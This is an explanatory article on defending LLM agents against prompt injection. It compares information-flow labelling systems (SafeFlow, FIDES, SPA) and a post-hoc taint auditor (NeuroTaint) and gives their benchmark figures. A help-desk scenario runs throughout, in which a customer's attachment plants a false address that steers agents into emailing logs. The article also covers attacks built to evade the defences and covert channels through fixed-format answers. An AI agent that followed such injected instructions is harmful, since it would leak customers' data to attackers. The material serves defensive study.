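SafeFlow's labels describe risks. Of the seven default labels, two mark sensitive sources, four mark dangerous actions such as sending data outside, and one marks attempts to override instructions. The labels stay attached as the software passes along messages, delegated tasks and summaries. It holds back irreversible actions until it can examine the whole workflow, and releases one only if the assigned task needs it and its target is authorised. SafeFlow allows labels to be added before deployment, and the company would have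 to add one for customers' data to follow a customer's address through the help desk's summaries.

SafeFlow uses a language model to assign some of the labels and reconstruct what each agent was doing. It then applies fixed rules, but these can act only on what the model detects, so SafeFlow reduces attacks without eliminating them.

| Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 69.3% |
| SafeFlow | 12.7% |
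| SafeFlow, with only three of the seven labels passing between agents | 22.8% |
| SafeFlow, against attacks designed to evade it | 20.9–24.5% |

These are averages over four benchmarks of harmful tasks, or results on a fixed selection from them. AgentDojo isn't among the four, so SafeFlow's 12.7 per cent can't be compared with the zeros for FIDES and SPA. SafeFlow kept much more of the agents' usefulness. They completed about 91 per cent of harmless tasks with it, compared with 95 per cent without a defence. It added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

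### When one untrusted item taints everything

A database can track which column a number came from, but a language model mixes everything in its context, so nobody can say in general which words of an answer depend on which passage. The cautious rule is to give the whole answer the strictest label of anything the model read. Microsoft warns that under this rule, one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless someone removes it.

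In the FIDES tests, turning on the checks cut the share of Slack tasks the ordinary agent completed from 93 per cent to 20 per cent. At the help desk, fifty search results will nearly always include some customer's ticket, and if the reranker keeps it, the answer becomes untrusted. After a few weeks almost every answer would carry the same label, so the label would not help the ticket agent distinguish between them.

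Some of the lost tasks should fail. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also the behavior an injection exploits. No labelling scheme can allow these tasks and still block injections unless someone specifies which files the agent may take instructions from.

One proposed solution is to label an output according to only the inputs that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which inputs affected a model's response, then generates the response again from those inputs alone. The discarded inputs can't have contributed words to the new response, but they may have affected which inputs the method kept. Skipping the second response would save computation, but the label would then depend entirely on the estimate, and influence is easy to underestimate. In Hsu and colleagues'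 chains, social media comments shifted an agent's opinion even when its explanation repeated none of their claims.

Explicit release rules can raise an item's integrity or lower its secrecy after a check. For example, the help desk might treat an address as trusted if it matches an entry in the list of approved repair firms. The guarantee then depends on how reliable the check is. A person can also decide what to release. Microsoft's version of FIDES can ask the user to approve a blocked action, naming the tool and the label that caused the block. Costa and colleagues warn that people who get many such requests tire of them and approve too readily.

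Fixed output formats limit how much information an attacker can pass on. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 64 fault codes carries at most six. Neither can hold an email address or an instruction. But the attacker can still choose which answer the quarantined model gives. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so a plan that branched on each answer would give the attacker a good deal of control. Costa and colleagues left fixed formats out of the version of FIDES they tested, so the zeros in the table are not evidence that these formats work.

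Labelling individual fields avoids some of the problem. For example, a mail server can often authenticate a sender's address, so the address can be trusted even if the message can't. But someone has to get each label right. Microsoft's version treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted but public. Treating it as untrusted is cautious, but treating it as public means that if someone forgot to label a database of customer records, those records could leave through a public channel.

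### NeuroTaint

An auditor can look for actual influence after the agent has finished, when there is time for slower methods. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, April 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which uses the log of a run to identify which untrusted sources affected which sensitive actions.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph of where each text went, including into memory and back out in later sessions. For each sensitive action, it then looks for traces of the source in what the agent sent or wrote. It checks first for a random marker it attached to the source text, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, measured with an embedding model. Comparing the action with short pieces of a long document helps when only one paragraph matters.

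An attacker can also change an agent's actions without the attacker's text appearing in them, as when a web page causes the agent to use a different tool. If NeuroTaint finds no shared text, it gives a language model the original history and a version with the suspect source replaced by something neutral, then asks whether the agent would still have taken the action. The model's answer is a prediction, so it can be wrong even when the log is complete.

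Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted data was meant to affect a sensitive action.

| Main evidence needed | Scenarios | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| A fragment of a long document | 15 | 15 |
| The effect on a decision | 40 | 37 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per execution.

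An 8 per cent false-alarm rate matters more when attacks are rare. If 100 of the help desk's 10,000 runs involved a real influence of this kind, the same rates would give about 94 correct alarms and 792 false ones. The false-alarm rate may be higher in practice, because the researchers used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of 0.60, for what they call safe-control policies. If these were the policies for the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the test relied on knowing in advance which runs were harmless, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

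NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.93 and FIDES 0.52, but this comparison deserves little weight. FIDES treats every path from an untrusted source as a possible influence. This is sensible for blocking an action, but by design it produces false alarms in a test of actual influence. The tested version also flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, possibly because of how the researchers connected it.

NeuroTaint examines an email only after it has been sent, so even a perfect audit could not bring back the customer's log. The audit could help with the clean-up by suggesting which of the thirty summaries written with the bad one in context repeat or paraphrase the false address, and which emails it affected. Ten of NeuroTaint's thirteen misses involved text with a similar meaning, so hiding all thirty summaries first would still be necessary.

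### Where to cut each flow at the help desk

The help desk can use these ideas without a full labelling system. For each flow, it can choose a point after which the customer's text has no effect, or can only influence a choice among a few options.

| Flow | Control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to document store | Label every passage with the customer who wrote it | The whole text |
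| Document store to language model | Give the model no tools, and label its answer with the strictest labels of what it read | False statements in the answer |
| Language model to ticket agent | Pass only a fault code and an action from fixed lists | A wrong choice from the lists |
| Recipient's address to email tool | Take it from the customer's record or the list of approved firms | An email to the wrong approved firm |
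| Access log to email tool | Check that every recipient may read the log | A log with the wrong label |
| Tool descriptions and error messages to ticket agent | Review each new version of a description, and treat error messages as untrusted | Text that the reviewer misjudges |
| Ticket agent to document store | Store each summary with the labels of everything the agent read | False statements, labelled as untrusted |

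The two checks at the email tool should come first. They take little code, and any theft through that tool has to pass them, whichever model the attacker has fooled. The fixed lists should come next. Labels on stored summaries take more work, because every component that copies text has to copy the labels too.

Tool descriptions need a separate review because FIDES treats them as trusted. SPA has a mode that hides tool descriptions from the planner, but in that mode it completed only 14 per cent of tasks without label checks and 7 per cent with them. Most failures occurred because the software couldn't match the hypothetical tools in the plan to real ones.

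Even if all these controls work as intended, the customer can still mislead an employee. Suppose the attachment claims that the manufacturer now receives error logs at a new address. The language model repeats this in its answer, and the software correctly labels the answer as untrusted. No tool runs, so there is no action to refuse, and the employee reads the claim. SPA can also remove untrusted text from what the user sees, but at a help desk that would hide most of what employees want to know. Showing who made each claim would help more, because the employee could then see that the new address came from a customer.

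If the employee doesn't notice and asks the ticket agent to send a log to that address, the address loses its taint, because both FIDES and SPA trust what the user types. The list of approved recipients would still stop the ticket agent from sending the log, but it wouldn't stop the employee from emailing it themselves.
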